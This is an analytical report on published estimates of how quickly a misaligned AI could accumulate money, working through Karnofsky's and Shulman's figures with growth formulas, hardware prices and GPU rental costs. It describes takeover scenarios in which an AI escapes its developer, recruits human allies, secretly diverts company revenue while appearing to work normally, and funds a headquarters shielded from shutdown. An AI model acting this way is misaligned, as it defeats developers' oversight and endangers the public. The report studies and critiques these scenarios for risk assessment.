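# Published estimates of how quickly a misaligned AI could amass funds

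## What an estimate of this kind contains

Several writers on AI risk have published rough calculations of how quickly a misaligned AI could become rich. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The calculations are part of the debate about AI takeover, the possibility that such a system might gain control over governments, companies and other human institutions. The estimates range from weeks to decades.

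Money matters to this debate because of what an AI could buy with it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes AIs with roughly human abilities that earn money, spend it on hardware to run more AIs, and acquire property and human allies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, included the same process in its definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) count a system as capable of this only if it can, among other things, make money and turn it into computing power. They write that a large population of such systems could spend its money on growing larger, training better successors, or paying people to commit crimes.

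If a takeover scenario requires the AI to buy things, it must also allow time for the AI to get the money, and a reader can check that schedule with arithmetic. Some scenarios don't require purchases. In one of Karnofsky's, human companies build the hardware and run the AIs themselves because it is profitable, while the AIs wait.

### The inputs

These estimates are usually back-of-envelope calculations that combine a few rough figures, any of which may be off by a factor of two or five. The result is accurate to within about a factor of ten at best, which is still enough to distinguish weeks from decades.

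The starting sum is the money the AI has on the first day. The number of copies is how many instances of the model run at once, each counted as one worker. Each copy earns some income per hour, costs something per hour to run, and needs hardware that has its own price. The AI reinvests a share of its net income in hardware for more copies, which also earn income, and spends the rest on whatever it wanted the money for. It loses part of what it holds when banks freeze accounts, cloud companies cancel contracts or police seize machines.

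Hardware prices are publicly available. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which draws on recent purchase orders, gives just under $5.0 million for a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, the processors on which most large AI models run. That is about $69,000 per GPU. Getting the rack running in an existing data centre raises the total to about $5.7 million, which works out to $79,000 per GPU. Power and floor space then cost $240,000 to $410,000 a year, which works out to 38 to 65 cents per GPU-hour. These prices are for small orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* cites Morgan Stanley analysts who put the same rack at about $4 million for the largest cloud companies, and its successor, the Vera Rubin rack, at $7.8 million.

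Income per copy is much harder to estimate. It depends on what the AI can do, who will pay for it, and how many other copies offer the same service. The number of GPUs a copy needs is also unclear, because a big model runs across many GPUs and those same GPUs serve many users at once. The formula below avoids that problem by using the price of hardware per copy.

### Payback time and growth

Let p be the price of the hardware that one copy runs on, w the copy's income per hour, and c its running cost per hour. The copy clears w − c every hour, so its net income equals the price of its hardware after

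P = p/(w − c)

hours. P is the payback time.

Now suppose that the AI spends all its net income on hardware for more copies, immediately and in any amount it likes. If it owns hardware worth W, it runs W/p copies, and together they clear (W/p)(w − c) an hour, which is the same as W/P. Wealth then grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = W/P, and so W(t) = W₀e^(t/P),

where W₀ is the starting sum. Wealth doubles every P × ln 2, or 0.69P. Doubling comes sooner than payback because the hardware that the AI buys early on starts earning before the original machine has paid for itself. A thousandfold increase takes 6.9P.

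Here is an example with invented round numbers. The hardware for one copy costs $24,000. The copy earns $12 an hour, day and night, and costs $2 an hour to run, for a profit of $10 an hour. The payback time is therefore 2,400 hours, or 100 days, and the doubling time is 69 days. The doubling formula assumes the AI can buy fractions of a machine, so with only one copy it would have to wait the full 100 days for a second. Once it has a few dozen copies, the formula is close enough. Starting from one copy, the AI has about 38 after a year. It passes $1 million a little after that, $1 billion after just under three years and $1 trillion after just under five.

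If income falls from $12 an hour to $3, the copy clears $1 an hour instead of $10, the payback time rises from 100 days to 1,000, and reaching $1 trillion takes 48 years. Cutting income to a quarter makes growth ten times slower because growth depends on the margin over running cost. When that margin is thin, a small change in either income or running cost changes it by a large proportion.

Two of the inputs are still missing. Write s for the share of net income that the AI reinvests, and λ for the fraction of its wealth that it loses per unit of time, whether to seizure or to hardware wearing out. The growth equation becomes

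dW/dt = (s/P − λ)W.

If an AI has a payback time of 100 days and reinvests everything, losing 1% of its holdings a day is enough to stop them from growing. If it reinvests only half, losing 0.5% a day is enough.

The formula also assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first, which is false if returns to scale are below one, meaning that 1% more copies bring in less than 1% more income. And it assumes that hardware stays on sale at a constant price, but rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the cost of renting Nvidia's H200 chips rose 160% between January and the autumn, and that of the newer B200 chips rose 120%. Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, set its October price for a B300, the GPU generation in the GB300 rack, at $9.50 an hour, according to Asianet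 Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Other sellers charge less. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $5.45 an hour in November for the newest group of chips, although that group includes a consumer graphics card.

Rents like these are a useful benchmark. Someone who buys a GB300 rack and rents it out around the clock at the Nebius price takes in about $83,000 a year per GPU and recovers the purchase price in almost exactly one year, or about 15 months if the GPUs are idle a fifth of the time (arithmetic). An owner who finds a customer can earn this without a capable AI. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a payback time of a few weeks. To pay for itself in five weeks, each GPU would have to clear about $94 an hour (arithmetic), roughly ten times the rent.

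An AI could also rent its hardware. It would then tie up perhaps a month's rent at a time instead of the full price of a machine, and if its copies earned twice their rent, its money would double in a month. An owner with the same income per GPU would need about four months (arithmetic). The AI's profit would depend on the rent, which hardware owners would have good reason to raise if they learned how much the copies can earn. An increase of 120%, which B200 customers saw in 2026, would turn the profit into a loss.

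### Whose money it is

People who write about AI and wealth use "money" for quantities that can differ by many orders of magnitude.

An estimate may measure the output of the whole AI economy, meaning the value of everything AI systems produce, no matter who gets paid. Karnofsky uses this measure when he suggests that a huge population of AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

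Another figure is the revenue of the AI's owner. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the annual recurring revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion in the spring of 2026. Customers paid that money for Claude's work, but it belongs to Anthropic, whose managers decide how to use it.

Controlled funds are money that the misaligned AI can direct, either through an account it operates or through a person who spends as it asks. In a footnote, Karnofsky distinguishes between humans who rent hardware with money their AIs have made and AIs that rent hardware for themselves.

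Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis that cost an estimated $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI owns the chips and uses them alongside Anthropic and the software company Cursor. A model running there might occupy a few billion dollars' worth of hardware without having any money to spend.

Revenue that belongs to a misaligned AI's owner can still help the AI, because the owner will probably spend much of it on hardware and run more copies. The AI could multiply this way for years without controlling any money. But it could not use the revenue for anything its owner would refuse to buy, and a takeover presumably involves many such purchases. A forecast of trillions in AI output is therefore weak evidence about how soon an AI could pay for its own plans. An estimate also needs to account for how the AI would gain control of the money, which is easy to leave out.

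### Takeoff and takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard terms for takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines takeoff as the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the same ranges and considers them in line with common usage. The ranges leave out takeoffs lasting weeks, which fall between fast and moderate. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length because governments could respond to a slow one in ways they would not have time for in a fast one.

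A fast takeover, as distinct from a takeoff, is one in which an AI gains decisive control over human institutions within weeks or months of starting to try. A takeoff could last thirty years and still end in a fast takeover. Karnofsky sketches a similar scenario, in which AIs mostly behave well while people deploy them throughout the economy, then act together when they have an opportunity. A takeoff could also take only a day and lead to no takeover, if the resulting system did not aim for one.

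How fast an AI needs to earn money depends largely on when it starts. An AI that has been saving quietly for five years can fund a fast takeover from a slow source of income. One that starts with nothing on the first day of the takeover has to earn all its money in the same few weeks or months as it does everything else. Estimates of rapid earnings matter mostly for the second case.

Some definitions of takeoff do refer to economics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This definition concerns the whole economy, and the funds an AI controls could grow at a quite different rate. The AI in the example above increased its wealth 38-fold in a year, from $24,000 to about $920,000, which is too small a gain to be noticeable in national statistics.

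### Three sums for comparison

Most published estimates give no figure for how much money would be enough. Karnofsky writes that AIs could amass "huge amounts of resources quickly", but gives neither a sum nor a date. Fixing some amounts in advance makes estimates easier to compare. $1 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion are convenient because each step is a factor of a thousand and so takes 6.9 payback times. A step takes 48 days if the payback time is one week, and almost seven years if it is one year.

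The table calculates what each sum would buy at 2026 prices. The first column of purchases uses Data Gravity's price for a working GB300 rack. The next uses Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2, including buildings, and gives the result in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by comparing a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The salary in the last column is an invented round number.

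| Sum | GB300 GPUs, in working order | H100-equivalents, at Colossus 2's cost | People for one year, at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 13 (under a fifth of a rack) | 31 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 12,700 (176 racks) | 31,000 | 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 12.7 million | 31 million | 10 million |

A million dollars would set up a small business. It would also rent 12 B300 GPUs for a year at the Nebius price, nearly the same number as it would buy outright. A billion dollars would pay for a substantial company with its own computing cluster, though the cluster would be less than 3% the size of Colossus 2.

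There is not enough hardware for sale to spend the trillion dollars on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. At Colossus 2's cost, a trillion dollars would pay for 1.5 times as many as had been sold. The buyer would also need data centers to house them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, a trillion dollars would cover about 23 gigawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had just over one gigawatt in November.

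Building data centres is slow even for people with plenty of money. Among the data centres that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Colossus 2, which is among the fastest of these projects, took roughly 16 months to go from cleared land to its current size. An AI that suddenly acquired a trillion dollars would therefore not have a trillion dollars' worth of new computers within weeks or months. It could try to buy existing data centres or the companies that own them, but it would need willing sellers and, for a purchase of that size, regulatory approval.

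## Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes rests on a calculation of how many copies of an AI its developer could run. He imagines that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, and after training the company can use the same computers to run copies of it.

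Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

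That comparison understates the copies' labour. A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 300 million copies would do the work of 1.3 billion employees, or about a quarter of the five billion people of working age (our calculation).

The number of copies that can run at the same time depends on how long training took, so the calculation doesn't determine it. Hardware that took a year to perform 10^30 FLOP could run about 317 million copies at once. Hardware that took three months would be four times as fast and could run almost 1.3 billion (arithmetic).

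### The biological anchors report

Karnofsky took his inputs from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "Bio Anchors", which tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the report treats computing power as the key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and how fast the available amount was growing. Her forecast is the date when the available amount reaches the amount needed.

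Nobody knew how much computing was necessary, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes several of them. Some start from the computing capacity of the human brain and vary with how far ahead the AI must be able to plan, from seconds to years. Another counts all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors. Karnofsky's figure is ten million times the computation used to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI when Cotra wrote, which took about 10^23 FLOP.

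In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls this method the best available for a "best guess" about timing, but considers it less trustworthy than a model of how Covid spreads because it is complicated and has little track record.

Karnofsky chose inputs for his count of copies that suit an early arrival of AI. His training figure of 10^30 FLOP is around the 30th percentile of Cotra's estimates for an AI with a short planning horizon, and he assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. Even so, 10^30 FLOP is about ten times what Cotra expects to be available in 2036. With 10^29 FLOP for training and her central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for running each copy, the same division gives only three million copy-years (own calculation), although her report implies that 10^29 FLOP would probably be too little to train the system at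 all.

Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a higher count than his. The count is the compute used to train the AI divided by the compute needed to run a copy, so an AI that takes more compute to train leaves its developer with more hardware to run it on. If 10^27 FLOP were enough for training, and running a copy took the same compute as before, the developer could run only about 300,000 copies for a year (arithmetic).

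The forecast in Cotra's report now looks about twenty years too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, its main error was in algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers train an equally good AI with less computing. Cotra assumed gains of around 30% a year, and later measurements put them at about 200%. Faster progress brings the date forward, but it may also mean that the first human-level AI is trained on a smaller computing cluster than Karnofsky imagined. Better methods can also reduce the computing each copy needs, so the number of copies could be higher or lower than he estimated. Many recent models also get better results by computing for longer on each task. If the first human-level AI works this way, each copy will need more hardware, so there will be fewer copies.

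### Supplying the missing money

Karnofsky says little about income. He writes that the copies "can probably be used to make more money and buy or rent more hardware", which could quickly raise their number to billions. He suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. But he finds it "hard to say how quickly" they could make money in the markets, and Cold Takes gives no wage from which to calculate their total income.

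An hourly wage and a price for computing are enough to fill the gap. The figures in the rest of this subsection are arithmetic.

At $100 an hour, a plausible rate for a skilled programmer, a copy working around the clock would earn $876,000 a year, and 300 million copies would earn $263 trillion. World output in 2021 was about $100 trillion. Customers cannot pay 2.6 times what the whole world produces, so the wage would have to fall long before there were 300 million copies. The copies might eventually enlarge the world economy enough to support such an income, but that would also take factories, power stations and other things that nobody can make by working at a computer.

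A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2021. Running one copy for a year takes 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which at that price costs about $31,500, or $3.60 an hour. The table shows what happens to 300 million copies as their pay falls.

| Pay per hour | Total income per year | Profit per copy per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $263 trillion | $844,000 |
| $20 | $53 trillion | $144,000 |
| $10 | $26 trillion | $56,000 |
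| $5 | $13 trillion | $12,300 |
| $3.60 | $9.5 trillion | about zero |

At $5 an hour, the copies still bring in revenue equal to an eighth of world output, which is a lot to expect customers to spend in the first year. But each copy's profit is about a seventieth of what it was at $100 an hour. So the number of copies alone is very little help in estimating how much money they could save or reinvest.

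If pay fell below $3.60, the original copies would probably keep working. The company already owns their hardware and would run them as long as they earned more than the cost of electricity, unless someone offered it a better price for the machines. But it would have no reason to buy hardware for more copies, which is how the population is supposed to grow from hundreds of millions to billions.

Karnofsky also describes how the copies could increase their population without buying anything, by researching how to use computing power more efficiently. If the computing power needed to run a copy fell by a factor of three a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten reports for training, the same hardware could run ten times as many copies after a little over two years. Copies doing this research would not be earning wages, however, and they would need hardware to test their ideas. OpenAI, in a September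 2026 account of how its researchers use AI agents, calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress.

Most of the income in the table belongs to the company that runs the copies. Karnofsky's AIs need some property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters", and he suggests that they might divert a company's resources while appearing to work normally. At $5 an hour, 300 million copies make a combined profit of $3.7 trillion, so diverting a thousandth of it would give the AIs control of $3.7 billion. Karnofsky does not estimate how much they could divert before the company noticed.

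### Starting with a few copies

Karnofsky's second scenario takes place in a more cautious world, where people allow human-level AI to use only a tiny share of the available computers. He describes this world, in a phrase borrowed from Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI escapes its developer's control, makes a few copies of itself and recruits a few human allies. The copies make money and acquire more computing power, and eventually the allies are running a huge number of AIs. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that, from the outside, this might look like some people renting servers for quantitative finance.

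In this version the AI has to support itself from the start, and its earnings count as controlled funds. High pay is also more plausible, because a thousand copies are too few to affect wages in general. At $100 an hour, they would earn $876 million a year and cost about $32 million to run at 2021 prices (arithmetic). But they would be doing the work of over 4,000 full-time employees, and a new firm with no reputation would have to find customers for all of it.

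Karnofsky gives almost no figures for this business. He doesn't say how many copies it starts with, what they sell, how much the allies keep, or how often the group loses money and machines when somebody gets suspicious. Without this information, we can't tell how long the scenario would take.

Under the growth formula from the previous section, going from ten copies to 300 million, a 30-million-fold increase, takes about 17 payback times. That is 4.7 years if a copy pays for its hardware in 100 days, about 20 months if it does so in five weeks (in line with Shulman's few weeks), and 17 years if it takes one year (arithmetic). All of these estimates are optimistic, because the formula assumes constant pay and constant hardware prices.

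The hardware assumption was already doubtful in 2026. The largest AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest goes to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download, and to uses outside language such as recommender systems, biology and robotics. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A group that wanted thousands more machines would have to outbid people who were already using them.

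### Objections to the 2036 scenario

One of the 2022 objections to Karnofsky's post concerned the cost of training. At $1 per 10^17 FLOP, 10^30 FLOP costs $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. Cotra's report assumed that a developer would be willing to spend at most about $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040.

Karnofsky's AI arrives in 2036, and the price of computing was halving every two and a half to four years, which weakens the objection. After 15 years at that pace, the bill would be between about $160 billion and $740 billion (arithmetic). The objection still counts against 2036 as a date, because even that is more than the report forecast anyone would pay. This is consistent with Karnofsky's footnote about using ten times the computing that the report forecasts will be available.

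The objection is weaker against the number of copies. Training and running a model both depend on the price of computing, so if that price falls enough to make the training run affordable, the copies become cheap too. The same fall would cut the cost of a copy to between $490 and $2,300 a year, or at most 27 cents an hour (arithmetic), so a copy could make a profit on work that pays a dollar an hour. Karnofsky's scenario therefore looks more plausible at 2036 prices than at 2021 prices, as long as customers have enough work for hundreds of millions of copies.

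Another objection is that research takes a long time to make money. A company has to turn an invention into a design, then into a product it can manufacture, test, get approved and sell. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years, and new energy technologies can take decades. The first company with human-level AI might have only six months to two years before competitors caught up. It could raise money sooner by borrowing or selling shares against its inventions, but investors would need to believe in those inventions.

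Karnofsky partly avoids this problem because he mentions trading strategies as well as new technologies as sources of income, and trading needs no factory or clinical trial. Software can also reach customers within weeks. But trading profits are limited, because a trader who profits from a mispriced share also corrects the price. A hundred million copies that all know the same tricks would soon compete away most of one another's profits. Even if the objection is right, the copies could make their first few billion dollars quickly from trading and software, but it is much harder to see where trillions would come from within the first year.

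Governments might also take the hardware before the AIs earned anything with it. If the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI, the winner might well put its copies to work on weapons, surveillance and even more powerful AI. The state would then pay for the hardware, and there might be no commercial income to divert. But a secure military computing site could also protect the AIs from shutdown, which is the purpose of the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario, and they would then need less money.

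The last objection is that a million employees who arrive at once are hard to manage, because someone has to decide what each will do and who will supervise them. This is fairly easy for a thousand robots in a mine, but office workers get in one another's way unless somebody organises them. Karnofsky doesn't discuss the problem in Cold Takes. The copies could presumably manage each other, research divides fairly well into separate projects, and companies would have had years of practice with weaker systems. But organising the work would still take time, and a scenario of rapid enrichment allows little of it.

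### How many copies run in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had some experience of running large numbers of AI workers. In September, it published figures on the AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

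This is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. It covers only one platform at one company and leaves out the copies of Claude that serve customers. But it does show that a company can organise tens of thousands of agents at once, with a good deal of human help. According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Automatic monitors check every action before the agents carry it out, and in August they blocked about one decision in 47,000.

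At $100 an hour, 30,000 agents working round the clock would earn $26 billion a year (30,000 × $100 × 8,760 hours), about as much as Anthropic's annual recurring revenue in the spring of 2026. Nobody pays the agents, and Anthropic gets its return in the form of better models, so the figure illustrates how quickly an assumed wage produces large sums, not what the agents' work is worth.

A company's hardware could support many more workers than that. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimates about seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It starts from an estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between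 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach seven million.

The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced seven million employees with these workers. It is still a useful check on Karnofsky's guess about how much compute each copy needs. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 10^14 FLOP per second per copy, those chips could run about 1.2 million copies round the clock. Seven million workers on eight-hour days do as much work as 2.3 million copies that never stop (arithmetic). The two results are within a factor of two of each other, though neither method is precise enough to expect such close agreement, given how wide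 the interval is. Karnofsky's guess was at least reasonable.

The training hardware Karnofsky assumed was much further from being available. At the speed that Epoch AI's figures imply, running 300 million copies at once would take about 125 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, that hardware would cost $4 trillion (this report's calculation).

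More recent forecasts involve fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "powerful AI" whose training hardware could run "millions of instances", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

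A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, and three million at 100 times human speed would match Karnofsky's 300 million. Faster copies would not necessarily earn proportionally more, though. Amodei points out that they may be limited by how quickly the physical world or other software responds. For example, a copy would have to wait as long as a person for a customer's reply.

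Current prices are the best evidence of what such work might bring in. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 could complete a debugging task for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 in wages. An AI that could charge the engineer's rate would keep most of it as profit. But anyone else with access to GPT-5 could offer the same work for a little over $10, so customers would have no reason to pay more.

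## Shulman's payback time of a few weeks

Carl Shulman gave his estimate in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Shulman is an independent researcher who advises Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would happen to the world once AI could match a leading AI scientist at research and run in very many copies. Shulman's answer included a wage and a hardware price, both missing from Karnofsky's scenario. He said that skilled people in rich countries often earn $100 an hour and that a GPU costs "tens of thousands of dollars". If one GPU can do the work of one such person, it earns back its price "in a few weeks".

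Shulman gave more exact numbers a year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. His example was Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000. If the chip earned $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of nonstop work. A person working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks to earn as much. Over a full year, the chip would earn $876,000, which Shulman describes as "close to a million dollars" of wages.

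The hardware price is still about right. H100 cards were on sale in July for $25,000 to $35,000, not counting the server, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) by Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Electricity at 50 cents an hour would add only an hour and a half to the 300-hour payback time (arithmetic).

The assumption that one GPU equals one worker is harder to check. Shulman bases it on his view that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. He told 80,000 Hours that the chip has much less memory than a brain, so a very large model might need 1,000 GPUs to fit. Those GPUs would run the model thousands of times as often as a brain could, so the average would still be about one worker per chip. Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy implies almost five copies per H100 working round the clock (arithmetic), but only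 on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. One worker per chip is therefore a reasonable guess for jobs that AI can do.

The memory problem does raise the starting sum. If the model needs 1,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, the smallest possible purchase costs $30 million, and the owner needs customers for about a thousand workers on the first day.

### From $30,000 to $1 billion

This subsection uses Shulman's figures to work out how quickly an AI could turn one GPU into a fortune, which he didn't calculate himself. The results are only arithmetic, and they ignore the memory problem.

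With a payback time of 12.5 days and continuous reinvestment, the growth formula gives a doubling time of 8.7 days. Doubling would take the full 12.5 days if, for example, the owner ordered new chips only once per payback period.

| Sum | H100s at $30,000 each | Continuous reinvestment | One payback time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 33 | 44 days | 63 days |
| $1 billion | 33,000 | 130 days | 188 days |
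| $1 trillion | 33 million | 217 days | 312 days |

So $30,000 becomes $1 billion in four to six months. This is one of the fastest routes to great wealth implied by a published estimate, and it requires a very large number of well-paid jobs but no theft or invention.

Finding those jobs would be difficult, because an unknown seller would have to build a business about the size of Anthropic's in 130 days. By then, the 33,000 copies would be earning $29 billion a year, slightly more than the annual recurring revenue that SemiAnalysis reported for Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

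Hardware would run short soon afterwards. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia sold $107.6 billion worth of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $1.2 billion a day. An AI with $1 billion of hardware and a 12.5-day payback time would spend $80 million a day, or 7% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. By day 164 it would have about $15 billion of hardware and would need to buy everything Nvidia sells to data centres. After that it could add hardware only as fast as Nvidia produced it, however much cash it had. The AI therefore could not reach the table's trillion-dollar row on this schedule, at least in the form of chips.

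### What growth does to the price of chips and work

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that 300 hours suggests a very short doubling time "if you could keep buying GPUs at those prices", but explained why prices would rise. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion worth of plant and equipment. It normally recovers the cost of that equipment over several years. If the industry had to double in one year, that year's customers would have to pay for a second set of factories, and chips would become much more expensive. He argues that the gap between the price of a chip and the wages it can earn is large enough to absorb the increase.

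A rough calculation from his figures can test this reply. Adding $100 billion to a year's revenue of $70 billion multiplies prices by 2.4. If the whole price of an H100 rose in proportion, it would cost about $73,000 and pay for itself in 30 days instead of 12.5. But an industry that doubled every 30 days would have to pay for its new factories in a month, not a year, which would push prices up much further. The chip's payback time and the time available to pay for the factories are equal at about 87 days, when a chip costs $209,000. This estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because TSMC receives only part of what a customer pays for an H100, and optimistic in another, because it assumes that factories appear as soon as someone pays for them. Shulman's argument still holds, because growth in the whole chip supply would slow the payback from under two weeks to about three months, which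 is still very fast.

The assumed wage is a bigger problem, as it was for Karnofsky's copies, because Shulman's scenario also involves hundreds of millions of AI workers. He told 80,000 Hours that in such a world the price of a lawyer's time would fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of toast. If the wage fell from $100 an hour to one cent, an H100 would take over 300 years to earn $30,000, so nobody would pay that much for one.

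Shulman can hold both views because the 300-hour figure applies to the start of the process, when AI workers are still scarce and employers still pay human wages. He uses it to show that anyone who can make another chip at that stage has an enormous incentive to do so. An early, small user of the technology could collect the high wage, but the figure doesn't apply to a population of AI workers large enough to transform the economy.

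Prices were already falling in 2026. Observer reported in November that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Token prices don't measure the price of an hour of work, and models that use more tokens per task can offset some of the fall.

### Renting instead of buying

An AI that rents its hardware pays only for the hours it uses, so it doesn't have to wait 300 hours to recover a purchase price. An hour on an H100 is cheap. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes the $2.74 from an index of actual transactions in mid-October and gives a median advertised rate of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many sellers, gives $2.82. The big providers charge more. IntuitionLabs checked price lists on 10 October and found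 $3.99 at two specialist companies, Lambda and Runpod, and $6.88 for Amazon's on-demand service.

At a rent of $3 and an income of $100, every dollar the AI spends on hardware brings in $33. The cost of hardware then places almost no limit on growth. But the AI can't spend its income until customers pay, and businesses often take a month to settle an invoice.

The following table shows calculated figures for three rounds. The AI begins with $30,000 and spends all its money on rent at the start of each round. The work takes ten days, and the customers' money arrives 30 days after the AI pays the rent.

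| Round | Starts on day | Rent paid | GPUs in use for ten days | Income received 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $30,000 | 42 | $1 million |
| 2 | 30 | $1 million | 1,400 | $33 million |
| 3 | 60 | $33 million | 46,000 | $1.1 billion |

The AI passes $1 billion on day 90. If the rent doubled to $6, the AI would need a fourth round and reach that sum on day 120. If customers took 60 days to pay instead of 30, three rounds would last 180 days. Doubling the delay therefore adds three times as much time as doubling the rent.

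A buyer of hardware would face the same delay, which would slow it down more. If each GPU's income arrives 30 days after the GPU does the work, the 130 days in the earlier table become about 354 (arithmetic). An ordinary invoice period is more than twice as long as Shulman's payback time of a few weeks.

Customers might pay sooner, since people who buy software online usually pay straight away and an AI with a good reputation could ask for money in advance. But the third round involves $1.1 billion of work done in ten days by a supplier that is two months old, and large companies take longer than that just to approve a new supplier. Pay would also have to stay high. If the AI earned $20 an hour and paid $3 in rent, it would need six rounds, or 180 days, to reach $1 billion (arithmetic).

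The supply of rental GPUs would probably run out even earlier. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a newcomer could not have rented 46,000 of them at short notice at any listed price. A fourth round would take 1.5 million GPUs, about a tenth of the AI computing power, in H100-equivalents, that Epoch AI estimated was running at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis also reports that rental contracts of three months or longer typically require a 25% payment in advance, so a renter who wants a reliable supply has to commit money before knowing whether there will be customers.

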